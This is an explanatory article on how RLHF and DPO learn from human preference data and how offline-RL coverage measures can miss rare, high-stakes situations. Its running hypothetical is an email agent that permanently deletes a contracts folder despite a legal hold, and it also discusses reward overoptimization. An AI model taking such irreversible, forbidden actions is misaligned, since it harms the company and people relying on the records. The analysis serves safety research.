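# Measuring whether human preference data covers high-stakes situations

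## How human preference data trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognize more easily than define, such as helpfulness or tact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps: train a model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages, alongside practice on problems with checkable answers. Other AI models also supply some of the judgments, but the leading developers do not publish what share.

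Human preference judgments are plentiful for everyday requests but scarce for high-stakes situations, in which one bad response can cause severe or irreversible harm. Coverage is how well the situations and responses in the data represent those that a model will meet and produce. How can a developer find out whether a preference dataset covers the high-stakes situations its model will face? Where it does not, is it better to steer the model away from responses with little data behind them or to collect the missing judgments?

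### One comparison

Suppose a company gives a language model access to its email, with the ability to search, send, archive and delete messages. An employee asks it to clean up the contracts folder. The situation is everything available to the model when it acts: the request, the earlier conversation, the tools, and their results so far. Here it includes a notice from the company's lawyers telling staff to keep all contract messages for a court case.

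The developer samples two responses from the model. In the first, the model lists what look like duplicates and asks before removing any. In the second, it moves everything older than a year to the archive. A labeler reads both and prefers the first. The situation, the two responses and the labeler's choice form one record in a preference dataset.

Real datasets hold many thousands of such records. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI later reused for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

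A preference record contains limited information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces one from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was also correct, but as Lambert notes, "chosen" means only better than the alternative, and both responses may be wrong. Some labeling forms ask how strongly the labeler prefers the winner, but developers usually reduce the reply to a win or loss before training.

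### From judgments to rewards

To turn verdicts into something a computer can maximize, developers assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that people tend to choose the higher one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(\text{ask} \succ \text{archive}) = \sigma\big(r(\text{ask}) - r(\text{archive})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

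A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1.5 gives 82 percent and 3 gives 95 percent.

Nobody observes $r$, so developers fit a reward model to the records. They take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For each record, they compute a loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$, and adjust the network to reduce it. If the network at first scores asking 0.2 below archiving, the loss is about 0.80. Once it scores asking 1.5 above archiving, the loss is about 0.20, and further adjustments from this record become small.

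Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict new labelers' choices on ordinary prompts. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the labelers they had trained on. Given how often the labelers disagreed with each other, that is close to the best accuracy anyone could expect. But the test used the same kind of prompts throughout, so it provides no evidence about unfamiliar situations.

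### From rewards to behavior

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each situation. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before preference training. Developers now look for a policy $\pi$ that earns high rewards without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

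Here $x$ is a situation drawn from a distribution $\rho$, and $y$ is a response. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, weighted by the constant $\beta$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses, so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the new policy often gives responses that were rare under the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is used mainly because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from. The penalty also preserves variety in the policy's responses.

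This problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by an exponential of its reward. Suppose the email model was equally likely to ask and to archive, the reward model scores asking 1.5 higher than archiving, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of asking over archiving then go from 1:1 to about 20:1, since $e^{1.5/0.5} = e^{3} \approx 20$.

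Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every text the model could write, so developers approximate the solution. The best-known way is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO samples a response from the current policy, scores it with the reward model, subtracts the penalty, adjusts the policy slightly to favor responses that scored well, and repeats.

### Training without a separate reward model

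Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the reward model and the sampling. Write $q_{\pi}(y)$ for the factor by which a policy $\pi$ has changed the probability of a response: its new probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log q_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

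The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the situation and not on the response. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards in the same situation, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the policy's own probabilities for the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\log\frac{q_{\pi}(y_w)}{q_{\pi}(y_l)}\right)$$

Each step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, hardest where the policy currently ranks them the wrong way round.

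The loss depends only on how probable the winner is relative to the loser. A policy that asks 95 percent of the time and archives 5 percent of the time has almost the same loss on the contracts record as one that asks 5 percent of the time, archives 0.25 percent, and does something else the rest of the time. This matters in practice because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, which makes other responses more probable. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that this can help. If the records contain only mediocre responses and the network generalizes well from them, the probability can move to better responses that nobody sampled. They also show that without such generalization, DPO can raise the probability of worse responses.

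PPO is an online method and DPO an offline one, but both start from the same fixed set of human judgments, as Song and colleagues explain. PPO also generates new responses during training, so it can detect and penalize drift in the policy. The reward model scores these responses without human review. Developers can collect more human judgments between rounds of training, and some do so many times. Ouyang and colleagues did this to a limited extent, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet had any preference training.

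Between rounds of labeling, training on preference data is an offline reinforcement learning problem, which researchers have studied for years. The task is to learn the best possible policy from a fixed set of records, with no chance to collect more. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the central difficulty as answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the records must do something the records do not show.

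### What the judgments leave open

The labeler who preferred asking to archiving gave evidence about one difference, $r(\text{ask}) - r(\text{archive})$. Adding 10 to every reward in that situation would change neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. A developer who sees a score of 4 in one situation and 1 in another therefore cannot tell from the scores which situation has gone better.

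The difference measures how reliably people prefer one response to the other, not how harmful either response is. If every labeler prefers a polite reply to a curt one, and every labeler prefers asking first to destroying evidence, the two sets of verdicts look the same.

A third possible response to the contracts request is to permanently delete every message older than a year. No labeler has compared this response with another, so the records contain no direct evidence about its reward, but the reward model will still give it a score. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text, and fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences between winning and losing responses. The score for deleting the messages therefore depends on comparisons between other responses. If labelers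 on everyday tasks tend to prefer responses that finish the job without fuss, deleting the messages may score higher for the same reason. If no compared pair differed in whether the action was irreversible, any weight on irreversibility fits the records equally well.

An error there can do a lot of damage. Suppose the reference policy asks 50 percent of the time, archives 49.9 percent and deletes 0.1 percent, with the same rewards and the same $\beta$ of 0.5 as before. If the reward model mistakenly scores deleting 3 points above asking, the exact solution raises deletion from 0.1 percent to about 43 percent. Doubling $\beta$ lowers that to about 3 percent, but the model then learns less from the sound judgments. Such errors can cause overoptimization, in which training raises the learned reward while the true reward falls.

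DPO does not avoid this problem. Its reward is built from the ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this ratio is poorly calibrated for responses the reference policy rarely gives and undefined for those it never gives.

A model often generalizes to situations where human judgments are missing. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code, and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although such prompts were very rare in its training data. But when generalization fails in a high-stakes situation, there may be no warning in the fixed records.

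### Missing situations and missing responses

In the notation of Song and colleagues, a preference dataset is built by drawing a situation $x$ from the distribution $\rho$, then drawing two responses from a distribution $\mu(\cdot\mid x)$, often the reference policy itself. The dataset can miss situations in the first draw or responses in the second.

A high-stakes situation may never appear in the preference data. For example, the data may include no comparisons for an agent handling email, or none in which the inbox contains a notice from lawyers. InstructGPT's data had large gaps of this kind. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12 percent were open questions, 11 percent were brainstorming, and none of the listed categories involved operating software on someone's behalf. Even within that material, labels for things such as harmful advice were too rare for the team to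 find statistically significant differences between models. The standard objective doesn't correct for these gaps, because it averages reward over the same $\rho$ that produced the data. If the deployment distribution, meaning how often situations occur once the model is in use, includes a situation that $\rho$ lacks, the objective gives that situation no weight.

This gap can also be partial. Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, so a situation can be absent from the comparisons but still appear in policy training. The reward model then scores responses to that situation based on human judgments about other situations.

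The other gap is a situation that appears in the dataset without its dangerous response. Labelers have judged the contracts request, and an auditor searching for legal notices would find it, but the labelers saw only responses that asked or archived. If the model deletes the folder in one of every thousand responses, the chance that deletion appears is about 0.2 percent with two samples and 0.9 percent with nine. Even across ten such requests with nine samples each, deletion would be absent more than nine times out of ten. An agent that received the request ten thousand times in use would delete about ten folders, even if training had not changed that rate.

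More samples, or a deliberately written bad response, can fill the second gap but don't help with the first. To fill that one, someone has to think of the situation or find it in records of the model's use.

For agents, one of the two gaps can cause the other. RLHF usually treats each prompt and response as a complete episode, and the next prompt comes from the dataset. An email agent's actions, however, change what it sees next. If it forwards an attachment, for example, it may receive an angry reply. Levine and colleagues warn that a new policy changes which situations come up as well as what happens in them. If no one sampled the forwarding step when collecting the preference data, no one saw the angry reply either, so the agent has to answer it without any comparisons of possible answers to learn from.

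## How offline reinforcement learning measures coverage

A dataset can cover one policy well and another badly. Ten thousand judgments about asking and archiving are good preparation for an email agent that asks and archives, but not for one that deletes. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning therefore measure coverage relative to a policy. They compare how often the policy gives each response with how often the data contains it, then reduce the comparison to one number. In the small example below, reasonable ways to do this reduction give results from 2.8 to 500.

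### The density ratio and its summaries

Suppose the dataset's responses to the contracts request came from a model that asks first with probability 0.899, archives with probability 0.1 and deletes with probability 0.001. Preference training then produces a policy that asks first with probability 0.5 and deletes with probability 0.5. The density ratio of a response is its probability under the policy, $\pi$, divided by its probability in the data, $\mu$.

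| Response | Data | Policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Archive | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 |

Deletion is 500 times as frequent under the policy as in the data. The many records about archiving do not help, because the policy never archives. If the data contained no deletions, the ratio would be infinite.

The most widely used summary is the maximum ratio, called the worst-case concentrability coefficient, which is 500 here. If an error averages 1 over the responses in the data, it averages at most 500 over the policy's responses.

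Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a gentler summary, the $L_1$ coefficient. It averages the ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right] = 0.5\times 0.56 + 0.5\times 500 \approx 250$$

This equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions: the average over the data of $(\pi/\mu - 1)^2$. (Huang and colleagues halve the divergence in their definition, so their version of the identity reads $1 + 2D$.)

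The $L_1$ coefficient controls how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from the data to the policy. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}$$

Suppose the reward model is exactly right about asking and archiving but 3 points off about deleting. Its root-mean-square error on the data is $\sqrt{0.001\times 9}\approx 0.095$, which looks very good. Under the new policy its average error is 1.5, about sixteen times as large, which is almost exactly the maximum increase the inequality allows ($\sqrt{250}\approx 15.8$).

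RLHF penalizes the KL divergence, which is only about 2.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for the same pair of distributions. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 500 is counted as 6.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty for moving this far from the data is only 1.4 points of reward, which is why a 3-point error could make deletion so common in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too weak and add a chi-squared penalty.

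The average ratio can also be small when the maximum is large. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions. To illustrate with numbers, if the rare action appears once in 10,000 records and the policy takes it once in 100 times, the maximum ratio is 100, but the average under the policy is just under 2. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage of averaging, because an error on an action that the policy seldom takes reduces average reward only slightly.

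So far the situation has been fixed. A ratio for situations and responses together has two factors:

$$\frac{\text{how often the situation occurs in use}}{\text{how often it occurs in the data}}\;\times\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

If inboxes with legal notices are ten times as common in deployment as in the data, the ratio for deleting there rises from 500 to 5,000. Huang and colleagues and Song and colleagues assume that situations in deployment follow the same distribution as those in the data. This sets the first factor to 1, so their analysis accounts only for missing responses and not for missing situations. Researchers who study agents cannot make this assumption, so they use the policy's occupancy, or how often the policy arrives in each situation and takes each action there.

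### One policy or every policy

The amount of data a developer needs depends fairly directly on coverage. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that in almost every guarantee in the field, the number of records needed is a coverage factor multiplied by the complexity of the problem, a power of the number of steps, and $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss. Under such a guarantee, a coverage coefficient of 250 requires 250 times as many records as a coefficient of 1. If the coefficient is infinite, more records of the same kind cannot make up for the missing coverage without further assumptions.

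The coefficient depends on which policy it describes, and nobody knows before training which policy will result. Early analyses therefore required the data to cover every candidate policy. Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári used such a condition in 2008 to analyze methods that repeatedly fit an estimate of future reward to recorded steps. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) state the modern form, called all-policy concentrability, which is the maximum density ratio over every situation, action, step and candidate policy. In the contracts example, the worst candidate always deletes, so the coefficient is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$.

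A method that simply maximizes the learned reward needs this much coverage because it may choose any response whose reward is overestimated. For language models, this requirement is impossible to meet literally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, so at least one of them has probability below $10^{-469}$ under any data distribution, and a policy that always writes that text has a coefficient above $10^{469}$. Xie and colleagues define coverability as the lowest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. For three responses, coverability is 3, reached by showing each equally often, so nearly all of the 1,000 in the contracts example is due to how the data was distributed. For unrestricted text, coverability is as large as the number of possible texts, so better data could not fix the problem.

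*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), by Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues, requires the data to cover only one policy, the one the learner hopes to match. This condition is called single-policy concentrability. In the example, a policy that always asks has a coefficient of $1/0.899 \approx 1.1$, so the data cover it almost perfectly even though they cover deletion very poorly. This partial coverage is much more realistic to hope for than coverage of every policy.

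The weaker requirement needs a different kind of algorithm, one that lowers its estimate for each action by a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of records about that action. With high probability, none of the lowered estimates is too high. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest lowered estimate, so that policy's true value is at least the lowered estimate for always asking. Its loss compared with always asking is therefore at most the margins on asking. If 8,990 of 10,000 records are about asking and 10 are about deleting, the margin for asking is proportional to $1/\sqrt{8990}\approx 0.01$ and the margin for deleting to $1/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.32$, but the margin for deleting doesn't affect the guarantee for always asking.

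Single-policy concentrability is still the usual assumption. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, point out that it holds automatically for the best KL-regularized policy when the reference policy also generated the data, because the best policy can only reweight responses that the reference policy already gives. The coefficient is then finite, but it can be large. With rewards between 0 and 3 and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{6}\approx 400$. If a developer uses preference data from another source, such as a public dataset of other models' responses, the coefficient may be infinite.

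### Coverage of pairs

Preference data gives only the differences in reward between responses, while everything above assumes that the data gives the reward of each response. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines coverage for this case.

A dataset can contain every response and still leave the important difference in reward undetermined. Suppose labelers compare asking with archiving in half of the records, and deleting with forwarding in the other half. Each response makes up a quarter of the responses in the data, so every density ratio is modest. But no record compares a response from one pair with a response from the other. Adding 10 points to the estimated rewards of both deleting and forwarding therefore leaves every prediction about the records unchanged, yet makes both look better than asking.

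Zhan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two responses in a record are independent draws. Even then, useful pairs can be scarce. In the contracts example, about 81 percent of records compare two asking responses, 18 percent compare asking with archiving, and 0.2 percent compare deleting with something else. Ten thousand records contain about 18 comparisons of deleting with asking.

Their coefficient measures errors in differences directly. Let $\Delta(y,y')$ be the true difference in reward between two responses minus the difference that a candidate reward model assigns. In the simplest case, with both responses and the baseline drawn from $\mu$, the coefficient is

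$$C_{\text{pref}} = \max_{r}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\,[\Delta(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu,\;y'\sim\mu}\,[\Delta(y,y')^2]}}$$

or zero if the expression is negative. The numerator is the error in estimating how much better the policy is than the data. The denominator is the error on pairs like those that labelers saw. The maximum runs over all the reward models that the developer is willing to consider.

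Zhan and colleagues prove that this coefficient is at most the square root of the worst-case ratio, which is $\sqrt{500}\approx 22$ in the example. If the reward model can be any function, the coefficient is about 11, the square root of half the chi-squared divergence. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coefficient.

The coverage coefficient can be much smaller if the set of candidate reward models is restricted. If every candidate scores all irreversible actions alike, comparisons involving other irreversible actions also count as evidence about deleting. The theory accounts for generalization in this way, which for linear reward models leads to measures built from the features of the compared responses. The smaller coefficient relies on the assumption that the true reward is among the candidates.

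The coefficient is zero when the target policy is the one that generated the data. The pessimistic algorithm can therefore, with high probability, find a policy at least as good as that one, whatever the data's coverage.

The guarantee also depends on how much rewards can differ. It is hard to tell the size of a reward gap from near-unanimous verdicts, and Zhan and colleagues account for this with a factor equal to the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. For Bradley-Terry, this factor is about 22 if rewards can differ by up to 3, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. The sample size they require grows with the square of this factor. That sample size is an upper bound on what is needed and is probably loose, but a reward scale wide enough to separate a clumsy reply from a catastrophe is still hard to calibrate from verdicts alone.

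### Judging whole runs

This is harder for agents, because a labeler who compares two complete runs of an email agent gives one verdict on perhaps dozens of actions. The relevant ratio is then the one for the whole run, which researchers call a trajectory.

Suppose the model that generated the data makes the right tool call half the time at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always does. Each step is well covered, with a ratio of 2. But only about one recorded run in a million ($2^{20}$) gets all 20 steps right, so the ratio for that run is about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove more generally that a per-step coefficient of $C$ can go with a per-trajectory coefficient of $C^H$ for runs of $H$ steps.

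They also prove that good per-step coverage may not be enough. In some problems with two or more steps, every learning method keeps losing a fixed amount of reward, however many comparisons it receives. Suppose half of the recorded runs searched the mailbox for legal notices and asked before acting, and the other half did neither. Each single step appears in half of the runs, but nobody can tell from verdicts on whole runs whether labelers valued the search or the question, and therefore how good an agent that asks without searching would be.

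Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found conditions under which the exponential growth disappears. They assume that the value of a run is the sum of a reward for each step, that labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that one policy, choosing each action from the current state alone, produced both runs. Searching and asking then vary independently among runs that pass through the same states, so a reward for each can be recovered from many comparisons of total reward. With per-step coefficient $C$, their algorithm needs on the order of $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to constants that depend on the preference model. For 20 steps, $H^4$ is 160,000, which is large, but it grows far more slowly than $2^H$ as runs get longer.

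A language model, however, usually has its whole history in view, so its state at step 20 includes the previous 19 steps. The per-step ratio at step 20 is then the same as the ratio for the whole run so far, and using it has no advantage. The result helps only if many histories can be merged into one state, for example by tracking which folders still exist and what the agent knows about the court case. Anyone who uses such a summary has to show that it omits nothing that affects the reward.

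The assumption that rewards add up across steps also matters. Ren and Xie prove that if a run of $H$ steps succeeds only when every step succeeds, any method may need on the order of $2^H$ runs labeled with their outcomes, even when the per-step coefficient is at most 2. With 20 steps and 10,000 runs, their bound still leaves an expected loss of about 0.245 in the probability of success.

The proof of the exponential barrier relies on success being extremely rare in the data, so that almost every label is the same uninformative failure. It therefore does not necessarily apply to every task that a single irreversible mistake can ruin. If most recorded runs avoid disaster, each success shows that none of its steps was such a mistake. The barrier is a stronger warning for long tasks that the data-collecting model almost always fails than for ordinary tasks with a rare disaster, where the problem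 is that few runs include the disaster.

Longer trajectories can also require more data when the records include a reward for every step. Hao and colleagues studied an algorithm that relies on the KL penalty alone, and the sample size in their guarantee grows as $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Adding pessimism removed the exponential factor and reduced the growth to $H^7$. The exponential appears only in an upper bound, so it may come from the proof as much as from the algorithm.

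Labelers can instead compare single actions. Zhan and colleagues also analyze this case, in which their coefficient splits into a factor for the situations and factors for the actions compared in them. They note that the developer controls which actions labelers see but may not control which situations arise. Comparing single actions therefore removes the product over steps, but it doesn't add missing situations to the data. It is also harder for labelers, who must judge an action by how well things would turn out if the agent behaved optimally afterwards.

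### Why DPO needs broader coverage than online RLHF

Online methods such as PPO have beaten DPO in several experiments, and Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on coverage. They assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the data, that the true reward is bounded, and that both methods learn a reward whose mean squared error over the data is at most $\varepsilon$. For DPO, this reward is the one implied by its probabilities.

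Under these assumptions DPO needs global coverage, which means that no possible policy makes any response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as probable as the reference policy does. We can see why by changing the contracts example so that the reference policy asks or archives but never deletes. If DPO's implied reward is too low by 0.05 on both asking and archiving, its mean squared error on the data is only 0.0025.

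DPO's probabilities depend exponentially on the implied reward, so the error multiplies the probabilities of asking and archiving by $e^{-0.05/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that factor is 0.905, so the two actions together account for only 90.5 percent of responses. The other 9.5 percent must be deletions. Nothing in the data rules this out, because deletion never appears there. Since the reference policy never deletes, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective falls to minus infinity.

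The proof shows only that DPO could return such a policy. Real language models also give every text some probability, so the divergence is large but finite. DPO then has a weak guarantee that its loss is at most on the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With the original probabilities, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 1,000, and an error of 0.05 on the data gives a bound of about 50 points of reward.

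Online RLHF escapes the counterexample because its KL penalty applies to responses sampled from the policy itself, including any deletions. Song and colleagues make this precise with one more assumption, that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The argument is short. The reference policy pays no penalty and earns at least $-R'$. The trained policy earns at most $R'$ minus its penalty. Since training picks the better of the two,

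$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The trained policy stays within a known KL distance of the reference policy, so the data only has to cover the policies inside that KL ball. The loss is at most on the order of $C_{\text{ball}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{ball}}$ is the largest density ratio of any policy in the ball. Since the ball contains only some of the policies, $C_{\text{ball}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$.

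With scores between $-3$ and 3 and $\beta = 0.5$, the ball has a radius of 12 nats. The policy that deletes half the time is only 2.8 nats from the data, and the policy that always deletes is 6.9 nats away. Both policies are inside the ball, so $C_{\text{ball}}$ is 1,000 and online RLHF has no better guarantee than DPO. Excluding the policy that deletes half the time would require a $\beta$ above 2.1, which would also weaken the effect of the sound judgments on the policy.

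Song and colleagues acknowledge that density ratios inside a KL ball can be exponentially large, and they assume that $C_{\text{ball}}$ is reasonable. They also conjecture that online RLHF needs more than single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of policies linear in fixed features, in which both PPO and DPO need all-policy coverage. The separation is therefore a good reason to sample from the policy during training, but it does not make the KL penalty a safeguard against rare responses.

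An experiment supports the claim about sampling. Song and colleagues created HyPO by adding to DPO a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses. They trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Compared with DPO, HyPO reduced the smaller model's divergence from the reference policy from about 45 nats to 27 and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42 to 46 percent. For the larger model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate rose from 44 to just over 50 percent.

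The same figures show a large gap between theory and practice. The $L_1$ coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. At 27 nats, the coefficient relative to the reference policy is therefore above 500 billion. No preference dataset is large enough to make a guarantee based on that number meaningful, yet the summaries improved. The reward model's success on ordinary summaries must come from its ability to generalize from one good summary to another, which a density ratio doesn't capture because it treats every wording as a separate response.

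### The tail of the ratio

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, keep the whole distribution of the ratio instead of one average. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response from the policy has a density ratio of at least $N$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

In the contracts example, the profile is 0.5 for every $N$ from 1 to 500 and zero above that. This means half of what the policy does is at least 500 times as common under the policy as in the data.

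The mean of the logarithm, which is the KL divergence, loses this information. A mean of 2.8 corresponds to a ratio of about 17, but no response in the example has a ratio near 17. A policy that always gives one harmless response, which makes up 6 percent of the data, also has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats, but its ratio is always about 17, so its profile at $N = 100$ is zero instead of 0.5. A developer who monitors only the KL divergence could not tell the two policies apart, even though a thousand records contain about 60 examples of the harmless response and only one deletion.

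Chen and colleagues use the KL divergence to bound the tail, proving that $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$. In the example, the bound at $N = 500$ is 0.54, close to the true value of 0.5. But the bound falls only with the logarithm of $N$, so a modest divergence still allows very large ratios.

Chen and colleagues originally developed the profile to study when a pretrained model gives good responses enough probability for later training to find them. In their setting, the model takes the place of the data, and $N$ is the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A response with a ratio of 500 takes on the order of 500 draws to match. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

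They also trained models on a graph reasoning task and measured how often at least one of $N$ attempts was correct. The KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, the coverage profile predicted success better than the KL divergence did.

In the same experiments, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not grow. Chen and colleagues prove a nearly length-independent bound for some simplified language models. This is a second way to avoid growth with length, but it is limited because the bound concerns how well a model learns to imitate text, not whether verdicts on long runs identify the right reward.

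The profile also distinguishes small gaps in coverage from large ones when every other measure is infinite. Suppose one in 10,000 of a policy's responses never appears in the data. The maximum ratio, the $L_1$ coefficient and the KL divergence are all infinite, as they would be if half of the responses were missing. The profile is 0.0001 at every large $N$, which is how often the policy gives a response missing from the data. It would be the same whether the missing response was an odd greeting or the deletion of the contracts folder.

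## Why average coverage misses high-stakes situations

The coverage profile does not account for the effects of a response, so to find the gaps that matter, a developer also needs to know how much harm an error would cause. The usual assumption that situations are as common in the data as in deployment also hides any situations missing from the data.

### Comparing situations as well as responses

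Collecting fresh responses does not remove this limitation. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze a form of DPO that gathers new judgments in rounds. Each round draws situations from a fixed distribution, samples two responses to each from the latest policy, and updates the policy on the judgments. For a simplified class of policies, they prove that coverage improves with every update if the rounds are large enough, and that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

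Only the coverage of responses improves, though. Their coefficient compares how much the features of responses vary under two policies, and it averages both quantities over the same situations. If the fixed distribution has no inboxes with legal notices, such inboxes affect neither average, so the coefficient can reach its ideal value of 1 for an email agent with no data about legal notices.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) also starts with a fixed distribution over prompts. Huang and colleagues further assume that every situation has positive probability, so their analysis excludes situations that only a deployed agent would encounter.

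Earlier work on offline reinforcement learning did compare how often situations occur in use and in the data. For problems with one decision per situation, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* divides how often a situation occurs in use by how often that situation and its best action appear together in the data. Extending this ratio to any policy gives the joint ratio introduced earlier, which has one factor for the situation and one for the response.

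Suppose one inbox in 1,000 contains a legal notice when the agent is in use, but only one in 100,000 does in the data. When there is a notice, the policy always asks first, as do 89.9 percent of the recorded responses. The first factor, which compares how often the situation occurs in use and in the data, is 100. The second, which compares how often the policy and the recorded responses ask first, is about 1.1. A coefficient based on responses alone would therefore suggest excellent coverage, even though the joint ratio is about 111.

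Averaging can hide the gap even in the joint ratio. With a response factor of 1.1 everywhere, the average over the policy's behavior in use is about 1.2, compared with 1.1 if the data had the right share of legal notices. The difference is small because the ratio of 111 applies to only one in a thousand requests. The maximum ratio does reveal the gap, but it is just as large for any harmless situation that is a hundred times too rare in the data.

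### Frequency, cost and error rate

To separate harmless gaps from dangerous ones, a developer can divide situations into classes and add up the expected harm per request:

$$H=\sum_k p_k\,c_k\,e_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of requests in deployment that belong to class $k$, $c_k$ is the average harm from an error in that class, and $e_k$ is the policy's error rate on that class.

Suppose one class of requests makes up a millionth of the total, and an error in it does a million times the usual harm. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and the policy errs 1 percent of the time everywhere, this class adds 0.01 to the expected harm per request, as much as all other requests together. But a random sample of a million comparisons would contain only about one example from the class, with a 37 percent chance of containing none.

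If the error rate in the rare class rises from 1 percent to 100 percent, expected harm increases about fiftyfold, from 0.02 to 1.01. The policy's overall accuracy falls from 99 percent to 98.9999 percent, a drop too small for any ordinary accuracy test to detect.

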